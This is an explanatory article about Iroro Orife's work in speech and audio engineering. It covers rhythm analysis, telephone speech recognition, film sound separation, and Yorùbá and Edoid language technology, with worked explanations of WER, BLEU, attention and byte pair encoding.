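# Iroro Orife and his work in speech engineering and African-language technology

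## Who is Iroro Orife, and what has he done in speech and audio engineering?

Iroro Orife (in full, Iroro Fred Ònòmè Orife) is an engineer who works on speech, audio and machine learning. As a graduate student he wrote software for analysing rhythm. He later worked on telephone speech at Marchex, a call-analytics company in Seattle, and then on television and film sound at Netflix. Alongside these jobs he has built open-source tools for Yorùbá and several smaller languages of southern Nigeria, and taken part in Masakhane, a research community for African languages. The bibliographic index page *Iroro Orife* lists at least 24 papers between 2009 and 2024, most of them co-written.

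Little about Orife's education is public. He wrote his master's thesis, *Riddim* (Orife, 2001), in electro-acoustic music at Dartmouth College, which dates it to May 2001. In the acknowledgments, he thanked Roger Dannenberg, a computer-music researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, for introducing him to the field and recommending him to Dartmouth. Some of his later papers carry a Carnegie Mellon alumni e-mail address, but the degree he earned there and its dates are not public. His papers list his employer as Marchex in 2017 and 2018 and Netflix by 2022, and place him in Netflix's "Audio Algorithms" group in 2024. They do not give his job titles or show where he works in 2026.

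### Some terms

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Engineers train both on a corpus, a collection of text or recordings. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech available for training, however many people speak it. Watcharasupat, Wu and Orife (2024) collected 3,478 hours of good-quality, permissively licensed French speech for *Remastering Divide and Remaster*, but only four hours of Yorùbá, a language with about 47 million speakers.

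The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate (WER). One lines up the system's output with the correct text, counts the words it substituted (S), left out (D) or inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A recogniser that writes "have a grey day" for "have a great day" has made one substitution in four words, a WER of 25%. A lower WER is better. Researchers report improvements in either absolute or relative terms. A fall from 20% to 15% is an absolute improvement of five percentage points and a relative improvement of 25%.

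Translation systems are commonly scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better. BLEU measures what share of the system's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also appear in a human reference translation, and it penalizes output that is too short. A good translation can therefore score badly if it uses different words from the reference.

### Riddim

Orife built Riddim to use in his own composing. He found it hard to pick out the individual patterns in a dense percussion mix, especially in electronic music, which often has no score. Riddim takes a single-channel recording, splits it into its instruments, finds when each instrument's notes begin, and estimates a pulse from the spacing between those times.

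The splitting is the hard part. Suppose two instruments play and two microphones record them, each picking up a different blend. Write X for the original sounds, Y for the recordings and M for the matrix of blending proportions. Then

Y = MX, and so X = M⁻¹Y.

M is unknown because only the recordings are available. Independent component analysis therefore assumes that the instruments are statistically independent, which means the joint probability of their signals is the product of the individual probabilities, P(X₁, X₂) = P(X₁)P(X₂). It then searches for the unmixing matrix whose outputs come closest to satisfying that equation. The method needs at least as many recordings as sources, and a mono track is only one recording. Casey and Westner (2001) removed that requirement in *Separation of Mixed Audio Sources by Independent Subspace Analysis*, and Orife used Casey's MATLAB code almost unchanged.

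Their program turns one signal into many. It first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and computes how much energy each slice holds at each frequency, which gives a grid called a spectrogram. Each row covers one frequency band and can be treated as a separate signal. Singular value decomposition, a matrix technique, reduces the rows to the few patterns that account for most of the variation. Independent component analysis then separates those patterns into components, each with its own time course and frequency weighting. Multiplying a component's time course by its frequency weighting gives a spectrogram for that source alone, which the program converts back into sound.

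Next come the note onsets, for which Orife adapted an algorithm by Anssi Klapuri of Tampere University of Technology. The program sets the negative half of each separated waveform to zero, thins out the samples and smooths what remains with a 200-millisecond window. That leaves only the loudness contour, S(t). The obvious next step would be to look for the steepest rises in S. But a slowly swelling note is steepest some time after it has begun, and small bumps on the way up look like extra notes. Klapuri's remedy was to measure the rise relative to the current level, which amounts to taking the difference of the logarithm:

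RDF(t) = [log S(t) − log S(t−1)] / Δt

A small rise from near-silence now counts for much more than a bump on an already loud note, so the peaks fall close to the note's true start. The user sets a threshold and a minimum spacing to filter out false onsets.

The last stage looks for the shortest pulse underlying each instrument's part. If the gaps between a drummer's strokes were exactly 300, 450 and 600 milliseconds, the pulse would be their greatest common divisor, 150. Real players are never exact. Orife therefore used an error function from Jarno Seppänen, also at Tampere, which takes a candidate pulse q and adds up the squared distance of every gap oᵢ from the nearest multiple of q:

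e(q) = Σ [(oᵢ + q/2) mod q − q/2]²

Very small values of q fit almost anything, so the program picks the largest q at which the error has a local minimum. It repeats the estimate every half second and gives recent gaps more weight, so the result can follow a change of tempo.

Orife makes clear in the thesis that most of these parts came from other researchers. His stated contribution was to estimate a separate pulse for each instrument, whereas earlier work had estimated one pulse for the whole piece. That choice suits music in which several steady pulses run against each other. In the thesis's section on West African rhythm, he called the lack of serious research on sub-Saharan rhythm "frankly baffling".

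In his worked example, Riddim extracted a kick drum, a snare, vocal chants and a whistle from eight seconds of Congolese soukous. The thesis gives no accuracy score. Orife called the extracted timing very promising but conceded that the pulse estimates had few practical uses in composing. Separation worked best with fewer than five voices, and the program did not run in real time, although live performance had been one of his main reasons for starting the project. When Orife (2013) publicly released the source code as *Riddim*, for archival and teaching purposes, he counted 20 citations of the thesis.

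### Telephone speech at Marchex

*Semi-Supervised Model Training for Unbounded Conversational Speech Recognition* (Walker, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017), which Orife wrote with three others, describes training a speech recogniser on phone calls handled by Marchex. The company handled over a million calls from consumers to businesses every working day. Public collections of telephone conversation were a poor match because Switchboard dated from 1992 and Fisher English from 2004, and their speakers mostly talked about suggested topics, while Marchex's callers were booking dentists and renegotiating insurance. Transcribing thousands of hours by hand would have cost too much, so the team had an existing recogniser transcribe the calls, then trained a new one on the transcripts that looked most trustworthy. This is called semi-supervised training because people check only a small part of the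 material.

The team started with a ready-made model in Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, and used it to transcribe 35 million utterances, about 25,000 hours of audio. They chose which transcripts to keep using two measures: a confidence score, computed from the recogniser's competing guesses, and perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a sequence of words a low probability. They built this language model from 20,000 hand-transcribed utterances. High perplexity helped the team find many nonsensical transcripts. For example, the recogniser had transcribed the Spanish "bienvenidos" as "be in they need to", and a Rihanna song playing on hold as "and uh and uh". The team discarded up to seven million such utterances. They also looked for the most common systematic mistakes, such as "chevy taco" for "chevy tahoe", and corrected each throughout the corpus. They trained the new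 model on the cleanest 5,000 hours.

On 7,000 held-out, hand-transcribed utterances, errors fell by a relative 35% for the businesses' agents and 19% for callers. Some of that improvement may be due to the new network, which had six hidden layers instead of four, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The new model also beat IBM's Watson service, but Watson had never trained on Marchex's calls, so the result is better evidence that matching training data helps than that the new recogniser is better. In the same year, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported word error rates of 5.5% and 10.3% for an IBM research system on two standard test sets in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*.

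In *The Marchex 2018 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Hahm, Orife and two colleagues (2018) kept the training data fixed at about 5,500 hours, but changed how the model learned from it. People had transcribed only 14 of those hours. The 2017 system had treated the recogniser's single best guess as the correct transcript. The 2018 system instead kept the whole lattice, a graph of the alternative transcripts and their likelihoods, so that training could take the uncertainty into account. The team also adopted a newer kind of network. They rejected a different design that made fewer errors in early trials because it needed 2.39 seconds of computing for each second of speech, which was too slow for production.

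| Source | Model | Agents, WER % | Callers, WER % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | Ready-made starting model | 22.1 | 21.6 |
| | IBM Watson | 20.0 | 22.6 |
| | Retrained Marchex model | 14.3 | 17.5 |
| Hahm and colleagues | Same Marchex model, new scoring rules | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| | New network, single best guess | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| | New network, full lattice | 7.1 | 9.6 |

The two papers' figures in this table are not directly comparable, because the team changed the scoring rules between them. They stopped counting "um" and "uh" and began treating pairs such as "gonna" and "going to" as equivalent, which lowered the agents' figure from 14.3% to 10.3% with the same model. The real gain in 2018 was 3.3 points across both sides of the call, from 11.5% to 8.2%, and decoding was about three times as fast.

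The lattices' contribution to the improvement is less clear, because in the full-scale run the lattice model also learned from transcripts made by a better recogniser. A smaller trial on 550 hours used the same recogniser for both versions, and the lattice brought no improvement for agents and 0.4 points for callers. With better training, the 550-hour model still beat the old one, which was trained on ten times as much data.

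Orife was first author of the third Marchex paper, *Audio Spectrogram Factorization for Classification of Telephony Signals below the Auditory Threshold* (Orife, Walker and Flaks, 2018), which deals with fraudulent calls. In "traffic pumping", small telephone carriers flood their own networks with automated calls to collect larger fees from long-distance carriers. During one attack, Marchex received 10,000 to 33,000 extra calls a day with nothing audible on the line. The paper's method had to identify such a call within two seconds, about the length of one extra ring.

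Their method reused the mathematics of Riddim, which the paper cites. They computed the spectrogram X of the two seconds of audio and factorised it as X = UDVᵀ, where the columns of U are frequency patterns and D holds their strengths. The faint noise of a line or device leaves traces in those patterns even when nobody speaks. They fed the three strongest patterns to a random forest, a classifier in which decision trees (here 100) vote on the answer. To train it, the team labelled 948 silent spam calls and 1,500 genuine ones.

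In cross-validation, 84% of the calls the classifier flagged were spam (its precision), and it caught 63% of the spam calls (its recall). The researchers put precision first because a false alarm could mean hanging up on a customer. A flagged caller could still get through by pressing a randomly chosen key.

The paper is most useful for its account of what went wrong. After the attack had died down, Orife and his co-authors examined a day's calls on one server and found 2,128 that the classifier had marked as silent spam but the phone system had not rejected. Of these, 2,100 contained pure digital silence, a signal with no noise, which Marchex's own equipment produced during transfers or just before a ring tone. The training examples had mixed this silence with real "dead air", and the team wrote that they should have labelled the two separately. They took the count as a sign of a very high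 false-positive rate, so the 84% describes the data collected during the attack, not the classifier's later performance.

### Television and film sound at Netflix

At Netflix, Orife again faced a shortage of labelled data, this time for speech and music activity detection, which marks where people are speaking and where music is playing in a soundtrack. The two often overlap. *Netflix Dubbing Technology*, Slator's trade-press report on a November 2023 blog post by Orife, Chih-Wei Wu and Yun-Ning Hung, lists uses for the detection in preparing dubbing scripts, subtitles and transcripts. Labelling by hand is slow. For one earlier corpus of 27 hours, three annotators each spent 130 hours on the music alone.

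*A large TV dataset for speech and music activity detection* (Hung, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes TVSM, a dataset of 1,608 hours of television from 13 countries, in English, Spanish and Japanese. The team labelled roughly where speech occurred using existing subtitle timings. For music, they used existing cue sheets, the records that productions keep of the music they use so that rights holders get paid. Both sources are imprecise. A subtitle stays up for at least a second however short the line, and the cue sheets were reliable only to within about five seconds, even after the team had corrected timing errors in roughly a fifth of the files.

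Cue sheets were available for only 656 five-minute excerpts, 54.6 hours in all. The team trained a model on these and used it to label the music in 2,563 complete episodes, another 1,538.5 hours. For testing, four volunteers annotated 20 further episodes by hand. Copyright prevented the team from releasing the audio, so they published spectrograms and other numerical features with the labels.

The table gives F-measures, which combine precision and recall into a score of at most 1. The outside model is the stronger of the two that the team tested on music. Its designers trained it on synthetic mixtures and real radio.

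| Test set | Outside model | Trained on 54.6 hours | Trained on 1,538.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, ORF TV | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Music, OpenBMAT | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Music, Muspeak | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Music, TVSM's own test | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Speech, AVASpeech | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Speech, Muspeak | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Speech, TVSM's own test | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

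Training on rough labels from real television improved results on most of the tests. The results on other groups' recordings are more convincing, since TVSM's own test could include other episodes of shows used in training. Muspeak was an exception. Hung and colleagues explain that its makers labelled singing as music only, while subtitles include lyrics, so labels based on them mark singing as speech too. They add that the outside model had been trained on part of Muspeak. Using 28 times as many hours of data raised scores by no more than three hundredths on television and YouTube material, probably because the first model's mistakes passed into the labels for the second.

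Hung, then an intern from the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran the experiments and did much of the writing. Orife's stated role, shared with Hung, Wu and Aaron Hipple, was to prepare and analyse the data and contribute to the text.

Orife later returned to a problem he had met in Riddim, separating a finished mix into its parts, in this case dialogue, music and effects. With eight co-authors, he wrote a 2023 paper introducing Bandit, a neural network for the task. According to *Cinematic Audio Source Separation Using Visual Cues* (2026), Bandit outperformed earlier methods. In informal listening tests at Netflix, however, it often misclassified unfamiliar speech sounds and the tones of non-English languages as music or effects. In response, Watcharasupat and colleagues produced a new version of the public training set in 2024, with dialogue in 32 languages, including Yorùbá. Bandit models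 trained on the multilingual data often matched or outperformed models trained on a single language, even for languages with plenty of recordings.

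## What did he build for Yorùbá text and speech?

Orife began publishing on Yorùbá while at Marchex, starting with its spelling. The language has three tones, and changing the tone of a vowel can change the word. In standard spelling, a grave accent marks a low tone and an acute accent marks a high one, while the middle tone usually has no mark. Dots under letters distinguish other sounds, such as ṣ ("sh") from s. Few phones and computers make these marks easy to type, so most Yorùbá text online lacks them. Without them, *ìlú* (town), *ìlù* (drum) and *ilu* (opener) are all written "ilu".

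Readers can often guess an unmarked word from context, but software handles such text badly. A speech synthesiser cannot determine which tones to pronounce, and a translation system trained on unmarked text leaves the marks out too. In *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation*, Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) found that Google's translations from English into Yorùbá scored 3.7 BLEU. When they ran the same translations through a program that restores marks, the score rose to 10.6.

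### Restoration as translation

In *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text*, Orife (2018) measured how ambiguous Yorùbá is without diacritics, using a corpus of about a million words. In that corpus, 85% of the words carried diacritics. Of the distinct unmarked spellings, 32% had two or more marked forms, and the average number of forms was 1.47. Among one-syllable words, which include most verbs, 64% of the unmarked spellings were ambiguous.

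A dictionary cannot settle these cases, partly because a word's tone can change with the grammar. The verb *tà* (to sell) has a low tone in "o tà a" (he sells it) but a middle tone in "o ta iṣu" (he sells yams). When the verb merges with the noun *ìwé* (book), as in "o tàwé" (he sells books), the low tone returns.

Earlier researchers had mostly used statistics about neighbouring letters or words to pick the most likely form. Orife treated the task as translation from unmarked to marked Yorùbá, which made training pairs easy to produce without labelling anything by hand. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, can represent à as a plain "a" followed by a separate accent character. Orife's program converted correctly marked text to this form, deleted the accents and dots, and paired each stripped sentence with its original.

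He then trained sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one sequence and write another. One part, the encoder, turns each source word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. A second part, the decoder, writes the output one word at a time. Early versions squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector. Attention removes that bottleneck by letting the decoder consult every source word at each step. For output word i, the network gives each source word j a relevance score and converts the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the encoder's vectors hⱼ:

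cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The decoder uses cᵢ to choose the word. One of Orife's test sentences was "emi yoo si si oju mi si ile juda", roughly "I will keep my eyes on the house of Judah". The model correctly marked all three instances of "si", with a low tone on the first and a high tone on the other two. For each output word, it gave heavy weight to that word's unmarked form. For the first and second "si" it also gave weight to the other, and for the third it also gave weight to the second. In a longer sentence, the model weighed words across a span of six but still wrote the verb for "carry" instead of "dry".

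Orife compared two kinds of network. The first was recurrent, which means that it processes a sentence word by word and carries information forward as it goes. The second was the Transformer, which relates all the words to one another at once. It computes three vectors for every word: a query q, a key k and a value. The relevance of word j to word i is

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. The network turns these scores into weights as before and uses them to add up the values. Several sets of such calculations run in parallel, so different sets can pick up different relations between words.

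The corpus had about 985,000 words. An online Bible supplied 910,401 of them, a language blog about 50,000, and a collection of transcribed speech about 25,000. Orife shuffled all the sentences and kept 10% for testing. The best recurrent models restored 90.1% of the test words correctly, and the Transformer restored 95.4%.

Four earlier studies had reported word accuracies between 70.5% and 93%, but each used its own private test set, and the study with the highest figure restored only tones. Orife's figures were also limited, because he had shuffled the sentences before dividing them, which left the test text about 92% Biblical, like the training text. He warned in the paper that the corpus needed more general text before the models would suit speech applications or business use. He also found that the models had learned to reproduce inconsistent marks in the training text.

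### From the Bible to the news

*Improving Yorùbá Diacritic Restoration* (Orife, Adélaní and colleagues, 2020) confirmed the warning. On Yorùbá news from Global Voices, an international network of journalists and translators, the earlier recurrent model had a word error rate of 58.17%. It made errors on contractions, loan words and variants of common phrases, and often replaced unfamiliar words with Biblical ones. In a sentence about Mao Zedong, it changed the word for "chairman" to Jehoshaphat and the word for "republic" to Samaria. A translation model can make such mistakes because it generates every word afresh and can change the words as well as their marks.

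The team set out to collect more varied text, including interviews, short stories, proverbs and a lexicon. They also scanned printed books from personal libraries. Commercial character-recognition software did not cover the Yorùbá alphabet, so they set it to recognise English, Romanian and Vietnamese characters, which together came close to covering it. The output still needed correction, and one expert, working part-time, spent two weeks correcting *Háà Ènìyàn*, a 20,038-word work of fiction. By contrast, JW300, taken from Jehovah's Witnesses magazines, supplied almost 11.5 million words, about 83% of the enlarged training corpus.

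| Training text | Recurrent model, WER % | Transformer, WER % |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 corpus | 58.17 | not reported |
| Plus a language-identification corpus | 33.03 | not reported |
| Plus interviews | 32.58 | not reported |
| All new text except JW300 | 31.87 | 34.40 |
| All new text | 20.40 | 23.10 |

Adding JW300 cut the recurrent model's error rate by 11.5 points, but the largest drop came from the first addition, a language-identification corpus of only 143,000 words. Part of that drop may reflect the order in which the team added the texts, since the first modern material could correct the most obvious mistakes. Still, it suggests that a small amount of suitable text can help more than a large amount of Biblical text. The Transformer, which had previously been ahead of the recurrent model, now had a higher error rate both with and without JW300. The best model still got about one word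 in five wrong, so a person would have had to check its output before publishing it.

### How do newer systems compare?

In *YAD*, Olawole, Alabi and colleagues (2024) introduced a shared test set of 3,330 sentences from news, talks, a book and other sources. One of their own models, fine-tuned on JW300, scored 71.4 BLEU on the Global Voices set, against 59.8 for the best 2020 model. Another scored 82.1, but they suspected that its training text included some of the test material.

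Their results also show that scores on different test sets cannot be compared. A single model trained on the Bible scored 88.1 on Bible text, 55.0 on Global Voices and 57.2 on YAD, and these differences came entirely from the choice of test. So the 2018 Transformer's 95.4% accuracy does not show that it was better than later models that scored lower on harder text.

In October 2026, Gali and Muhammad reported in *Yo-ByT5* that their model of the same name had a word error rate of 14.86% on YAD. Most language models use a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, but Yo-ByT5 reads and writes bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. This should make it easier to copy a word exactly and change only its marks. Only 0.84% of Yo-ByT5's errors involved adding, dropping or replacing a word, compared with 26.42% for mT5-base, an older model of similar accuracy and about twice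 the size. Another model with the same architecture as Yo-ByT5 altered the text in almost 60% of its errors, so the byte-based design was not sufficient by itself. Gali and Muhammad acknowledge that 78% of their training sentences were Biblical, the same imbalance that had weakened Orife's first models.

A shared test set does not solve the problem if researchers score it differently. Ayoola and Olukanmi's *Automatic Diacritization Models for a High-Population Low-Resource African Language (Yorùbá)* (2026) also uses YAD. It tests mT5-base, two commercial language models and an early sequence-to-sequence model it calls the "2018 Volta Baseline". In the table, the character error rate (CER) applies the WER formula to characters, and the diacritic error rate (DER) measures how often a model gets the marks wrong.

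| Study | Model | WER % | CER % | DER % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gali and Muhammad | Yo-ByT5 | 14.86 | 3.48 | 10.14 |
| | mT5-base | 14.47 | 4.38 | 10.28 |
| | gpt-oss:120b | 36.78 | 10.31 | 28.42 |
| Ayoola and Olukanmi | mT5-base | 18.34 | 34.85 | 43.37 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.96 | 35.68 | 44.84 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 38.05 | 54.01 | 62.64 |
| | 2018 Volta Baseline | not given in the abstract | 92.37 | 94.42 |

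The two studies' diacritic error rates for mT5-base differ by a factor of four. Different scoring methods probably explain much of the gap. Gali and Muhammad corrected inconsistent character codes in the test set and matched up the words before checking their marks. Ayoola and Olukanmi's character error rate is nearly double their word error rate, which is unusual because a word with one wrong mark still has mostly correct characters.

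Both studies found that the best specialised model beat the general-purpose language models, though Gemini 3.1 Pro came within a point of mT5-base on words. But on another test set, Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki (2026) found in *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?* that many general-purpose models beat the specialised ones. It is still unclear which approach is better, but the 2018 model is now far behind, at least on Ayoola and Olukanmi's test.

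### Recording Yorùbá speech

Orife's next large Yorùbá project was a speech corpus, ÌròyìnSpeech. In April 2022 the linguist Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún, who had reviewed the text for Orife's 2018 paper, won a €20,000 grant for the project from Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated. Orife, Anuoluwapo Aremu, Tolúlọpẹ́ Ògúnrẹ̀mí and David Adelani worked on the corpus with him. They wanted modern, secular speech that could be used for both speech recognition and synthesis.

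*ÌròyìnSpeech* (Ógúnrèmí, Túbọ̀sún and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team prepared about 23,000 sentences. Roughly 11,000 came from news collections. The rest came from Túbọ̀sún's unpublished translations of short stories or were new sentences the team wrote on similar themes. The team checked the marks on every word and replaced many foreign names with Yorùbá ones so that readers would not slip into English pronunciation mid-sentence.

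Recording went slowly at first. The team recorded the first five hours in Audacity, a general audio editor, and had to cut each long recording by hand into one file per sentence. In Imminent's *Making Machines Speak Yorùbá*, Túbọ̀sún recalls that Orife designed a replacement, the Yorùbá Voice Speech Recorder, based on the problems from these sessions. It displays sentences one at a time from a prepared list, usually of 250. The speaker can record a sentence, play it back or delete a bad take. The program leaves out the conversation between takes, saves each sentence as a separate audio file and adds it to an index that links the recording to its text. The team used it for more than 65% of the lines they recorded themselves.

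Even with the tool, team members listened to every line and re-recorded those with stammers, paper noise or distortion that they could not repair. The project took almost two years instead of the planned eighteen months.

| Part of the corpus | Speakers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Studio recordings for speech recognition | 80 | 26 h |
| Studio recordings for speech synthesis | 2 | 10 h 11 min |
| Mozilla Common Voice, a crowdsourcing site | 108 | 6 h |

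These add up to 42 hours 11 minutes. The paper's abstract lists 42 hours of studio recordings plus six hours from Common Voice, but its breakdown gives about 36 hours of studio recordings.

The synthesis experiments gave direct evidence that the marks matter. The team trained male and female voices on text with and without them, then asked 70 people to rate how natural the voices sounded on the usual five-point scale. The male voice scored 3.98 with marks and 1.86 without, and the female voice scored 2.82 with marks and 1.50 without. The team concluded that about five hours of speech can produce a high-fidelity voice, but the female voice's 2.82 makes that less certain.

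For speech recognition, a network trained only on the new corpus had a word error rate of 69.7%. The team reduced this to 40.6% by adapting wav2vec 2.0, a model already trained on recordings in 128 languages, and then to 23.8% by adding a simple language model that favours likely sequences of three words. Ógúnrèmí and colleagues (2024) reported 21.5% in the published version. The speakers read prepared sentences in a recording booth, so ordinary conversation would probably produce more errors.

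Orife also co-wrote *BibleTTS* (Meyer, Adelani and colleagues, 2022) with 19 others. *BibleTTS* released a corpus of Bible recordings, with up to 86 hours of studio-quality speech by a single speaker for each of ten African languages, including Yorùbá. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) has since extended the approach to 37 languages.

In October 2026 the ÌròyìnSpeech team released their text separately, which made it available for work on diacritic restoration. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (Túbọ̀sún, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) credits Orife with the recording application, the scripts that validated the data and part of the data processing. The release contains 24,905 sentences. Its licence bars commercial use because some of the source material carried that restriction.

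While preparing the corpus, the team found that more than 60% of its lines stored some accented letters as two characters, although Unicode has a single character for each. The two versions look identical on screen, but a computer treats them as different, so a search for one can miss the other. The team converted the whole corpus to one standard form.

They also compared 1,112 sentences with the originals in the news collections they came from. The two sets of editors agreed on the marks of only about 95% of words. Some of the differences were corrections and others were probably new mistakes. Since careful editors disagree this often, a gap of a point or two between restoration systems may mean little.

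### Niger-Volta LTI

Orife lists his affiliation in his Yorùbá papers as the Niger-Volta Language Technologies Institute. Three of his six co-authors on the 2020 paper also listed it, one of them alongside a university. Although it is called an institute, its public pages show an open-source group and mention no premises, paid staff or funding. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the group says it works on speech recognition, language identification, machine translation and language processing for West African languages, and gives its location as "Naija, Germany, Yankee → International".

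Niger-Volta LTI's 25 code repositories include the speech recorder and Ìrànlọ́wọ́, a library for cleaning and analysing Yorùbá text. Another holds tools for building audio corpora in Yorùbá, Urhobo, Ẹ̀dó, Ewe and Igbo. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists Niger-Volta LTI as a "community" with four members. The group has published two small ÌròyìnSpeech test sets there, but no models.

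## What did his translation models for four Edoid languages show?

In March 2020 Orife published *Towards Neural Machine Translation for Edoid Languages*, a sole-author paper in which he trained models to translate between English and Èdó, Ésán, Urhobo and Isoko. These four languages have far fewer speakers than Yorùbá, and researchers have studied them much less.

The four languages belong to the Edoid family, which has more than two dozen members in southern Nigeria, mostly in Edo and Delta states. About ten million people speak an Edoid language as a first or second language. The family is named after Èdó, its most widely spoken member. Èdó and Ésán are in the North-Central branch, and Urhobo and Isoko are in the Southwestern branch. Nigeria has more than 500 languages, but most language-technology research there has dealt with Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin.

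### The argument about unequal access

Orife writes that many Nigerian languages have lost their former prestige and public uses to English and Nigerian Pidgin. Their speakers have poorer access to information, communications, health care and security, and take less part in political and civic life. Technology that works only in languages with plenty of data widens the gap, because each new service goes to people who already had the most. He thinks translation software could help to close it.

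His experiment tests only whether a standard translation model can learn anything useful from existing text, which is a small part of that argument. He describes the work as a study of "feasibility" and the models as baselines. The experiment doesn't test whether a translated health leaflet would help someone who now goes without one. That depends on whether the person can read the language, whether they already get by in English or Pidgin, and how often the translation gets something important wrong.

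Later researchers have made similar arguments and raised some doubts. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, argue that minority languages without digital tools are lost faster because younger speakers turn to languages that have them. They acknowledge the objection that outsiders may collect a community's language data and give little back. *SMOL* (2025), which describes a Google collection of professional translations, warns that users may overestimate the quality of machine translation in these languages. The SMOL team consulted native speakers of every language in the collection and found only enthusiasm, but they acknowledge that some people may not want technology to support their language.

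### The corpus and the models

A translation model learns from parallel text, meaning sentences matched with their translations. Orife took his from JW300, which he also used for Yorùbá. Agić and Vulić (2019) built this corpus mainly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!* on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website and matched the sentences automatically. It held 109 million sentences in more than 300 languages, over 100 of them African, and averaged about 100,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages.

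Orife's four languages were far from that average. Isoko had 214,546 training sentences and Ésán only 4,128. The difference reflects how much the Jehovah's Witnesses had translated into each language, not how many people speak it. Isoko had about 680,000 native speakers in 2020, while one recent estimate for Ésán is three million.

For each language, Orife trained a Transformer, the same design he had used for Yorùbá tone marks. He started from a code notebook that Masakhane shared and ran it on Google Colab, which provides free graphics processors through a web browser, so other researchers could repeat the work without buying hardware.

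He also compared splitting the text into whole words with splitting it into smaller units by byte pair encoding. A model that works with whole words cannot handle a word outside its fixed vocabulary. This is a serious problem with only a few thousand training sentences, because new text will contain many words that don't appear in them. Byte pair encoding gets around this by building the vocabulary from pieces of words. It first splits every word into letters, then joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often, and repeats the joining step a set number of times.

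Suppose a tiny training text contains "teach" six times, "teaching" four times and "preaching" five times. The first six joins would be:

| Units joined | Times they occur together | "teaching" is now |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | t e a c h i n g |
| e + a | 15 | t ea c h i n g |
| ea + c | 15 | t eac h i n g |
| eac + h | 15 | t each i n g |
| t + each | 10 | teach i n g |
| i + n | 9 | teach in g |
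| in + g | 9 | teach ing |

The model can now represent "reaching", which was not in the training text, as "r", "each" and "ing". The pieces need not be meaningful parts of the word, and "each" is not one here. But splitting words also turns sentences into longer sequences, which gives the model more chances to make errors.

### Did more text give better translations?

With byte pair encoding, the models had these scores on held-out JW300 sentences:

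| Language | Training sentences | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ésán | 4,128 | 6.25 |
| Èdó | 10,188 | 12.49 |
| Urhobo | 25,610 | 28.82 |
| Isoko | 214,546 | 38.05 |

The Isoko model scored slightly higher with whole words, at 38.91. Its more than 200,000 training sentences probably included most of the test words, so there was less to gain from splitting words up. But a difference of 0.86 points is too small to show that either method is better.

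A BLEU score is not the percentage of words that are right. With p₁ to p₄ as the shares of matching one- to four-word sequences, the formula is:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

B is the penalty for short output, and equals 1 when there is none. If every word had the same chance p of matching, whatever came before it, a sequence of n words would match with probability pⁿ, and the score with no penalty would be 100 × p^2.5. On that assumption, about 33% of the words would match for Ésán, 44% for Èdó, 61% for Urhobo and 68% for Isoko. This is a rough simplification because real matches come in clusters, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that most of the Ésán model's words were wrong or at least different from the reference.

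The four languages rank in the same order by score as by amount of training text, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The gains are less regular. For each doubling of the training text, the score rises by about 4.8 points from Ésán to Èdó, 12.3 from Èdó to Urhobo, and 3.0 from Urhobo to Isoko. Diminishing returns could explain the small last figure, but not the large middle one.

Something other than the amount of training data may therefore have helped Urhobo. Its spelling may be more consistent in JW300, its sentences more repetitive, or their automatic matching with English more accurate. The four languages also differ in grammar, and each had its own test sentences, so BLEU scores are not necessarily comparable between them. Training several Isoko models on random samples of 4,128, 10,188 and 25,610 sentences, then scoring them all on the same Isoko test set, would better isolate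 the effect of data quantity.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, did find that translation quality tended to rise with the amount of parallel text. It covered 1,560 languages and used part of the Bible as the test. Quality changed noticeably at about 40,000 and one million items, most of them single sentences. Three of Orife's four training sets fall below the lower mark. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 items were still translated well, perhaps because they closely resemble a language with plenty of data. A few with more than a million were translated badly, which the team attributed to poor or very narrow text, among other possible causes.

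The training method matters too. *Developing an English-Efik Corpus and Machine Translation System for Digitization Inclusion* (2026) reports a BLEU score of 26.64 for Efik, another southern Nigerian language, with 13,865 sentence pairs. That score is more than twice Orife's for Èdó, with only about a third more text. The Efik researchers adapted a model already trained on other text. The comparison is loose because the test sets differ, but it suggests that higher scores than Orife's were possible with so little data.

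A more serious limitation is that the training and test sentences came from the same religious source. A model could score well by learning the magazines' stock phrases and still fail on a doctor's instructions or a conversation at a market. Orife's Yorùbá work had already shown how badly a model trained mostly on the Bible could do on news. Alastruey and colleagues, who use the Bible for both training and testing, warn about its narrow subject matter and add that a model trained to write biblical language would sound unnatural. So even Isoko's score of 38 is little evidence of how well the model would translate text about health care or politics, the areas where Orife hoped translation would help.

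### What happened to JW300?

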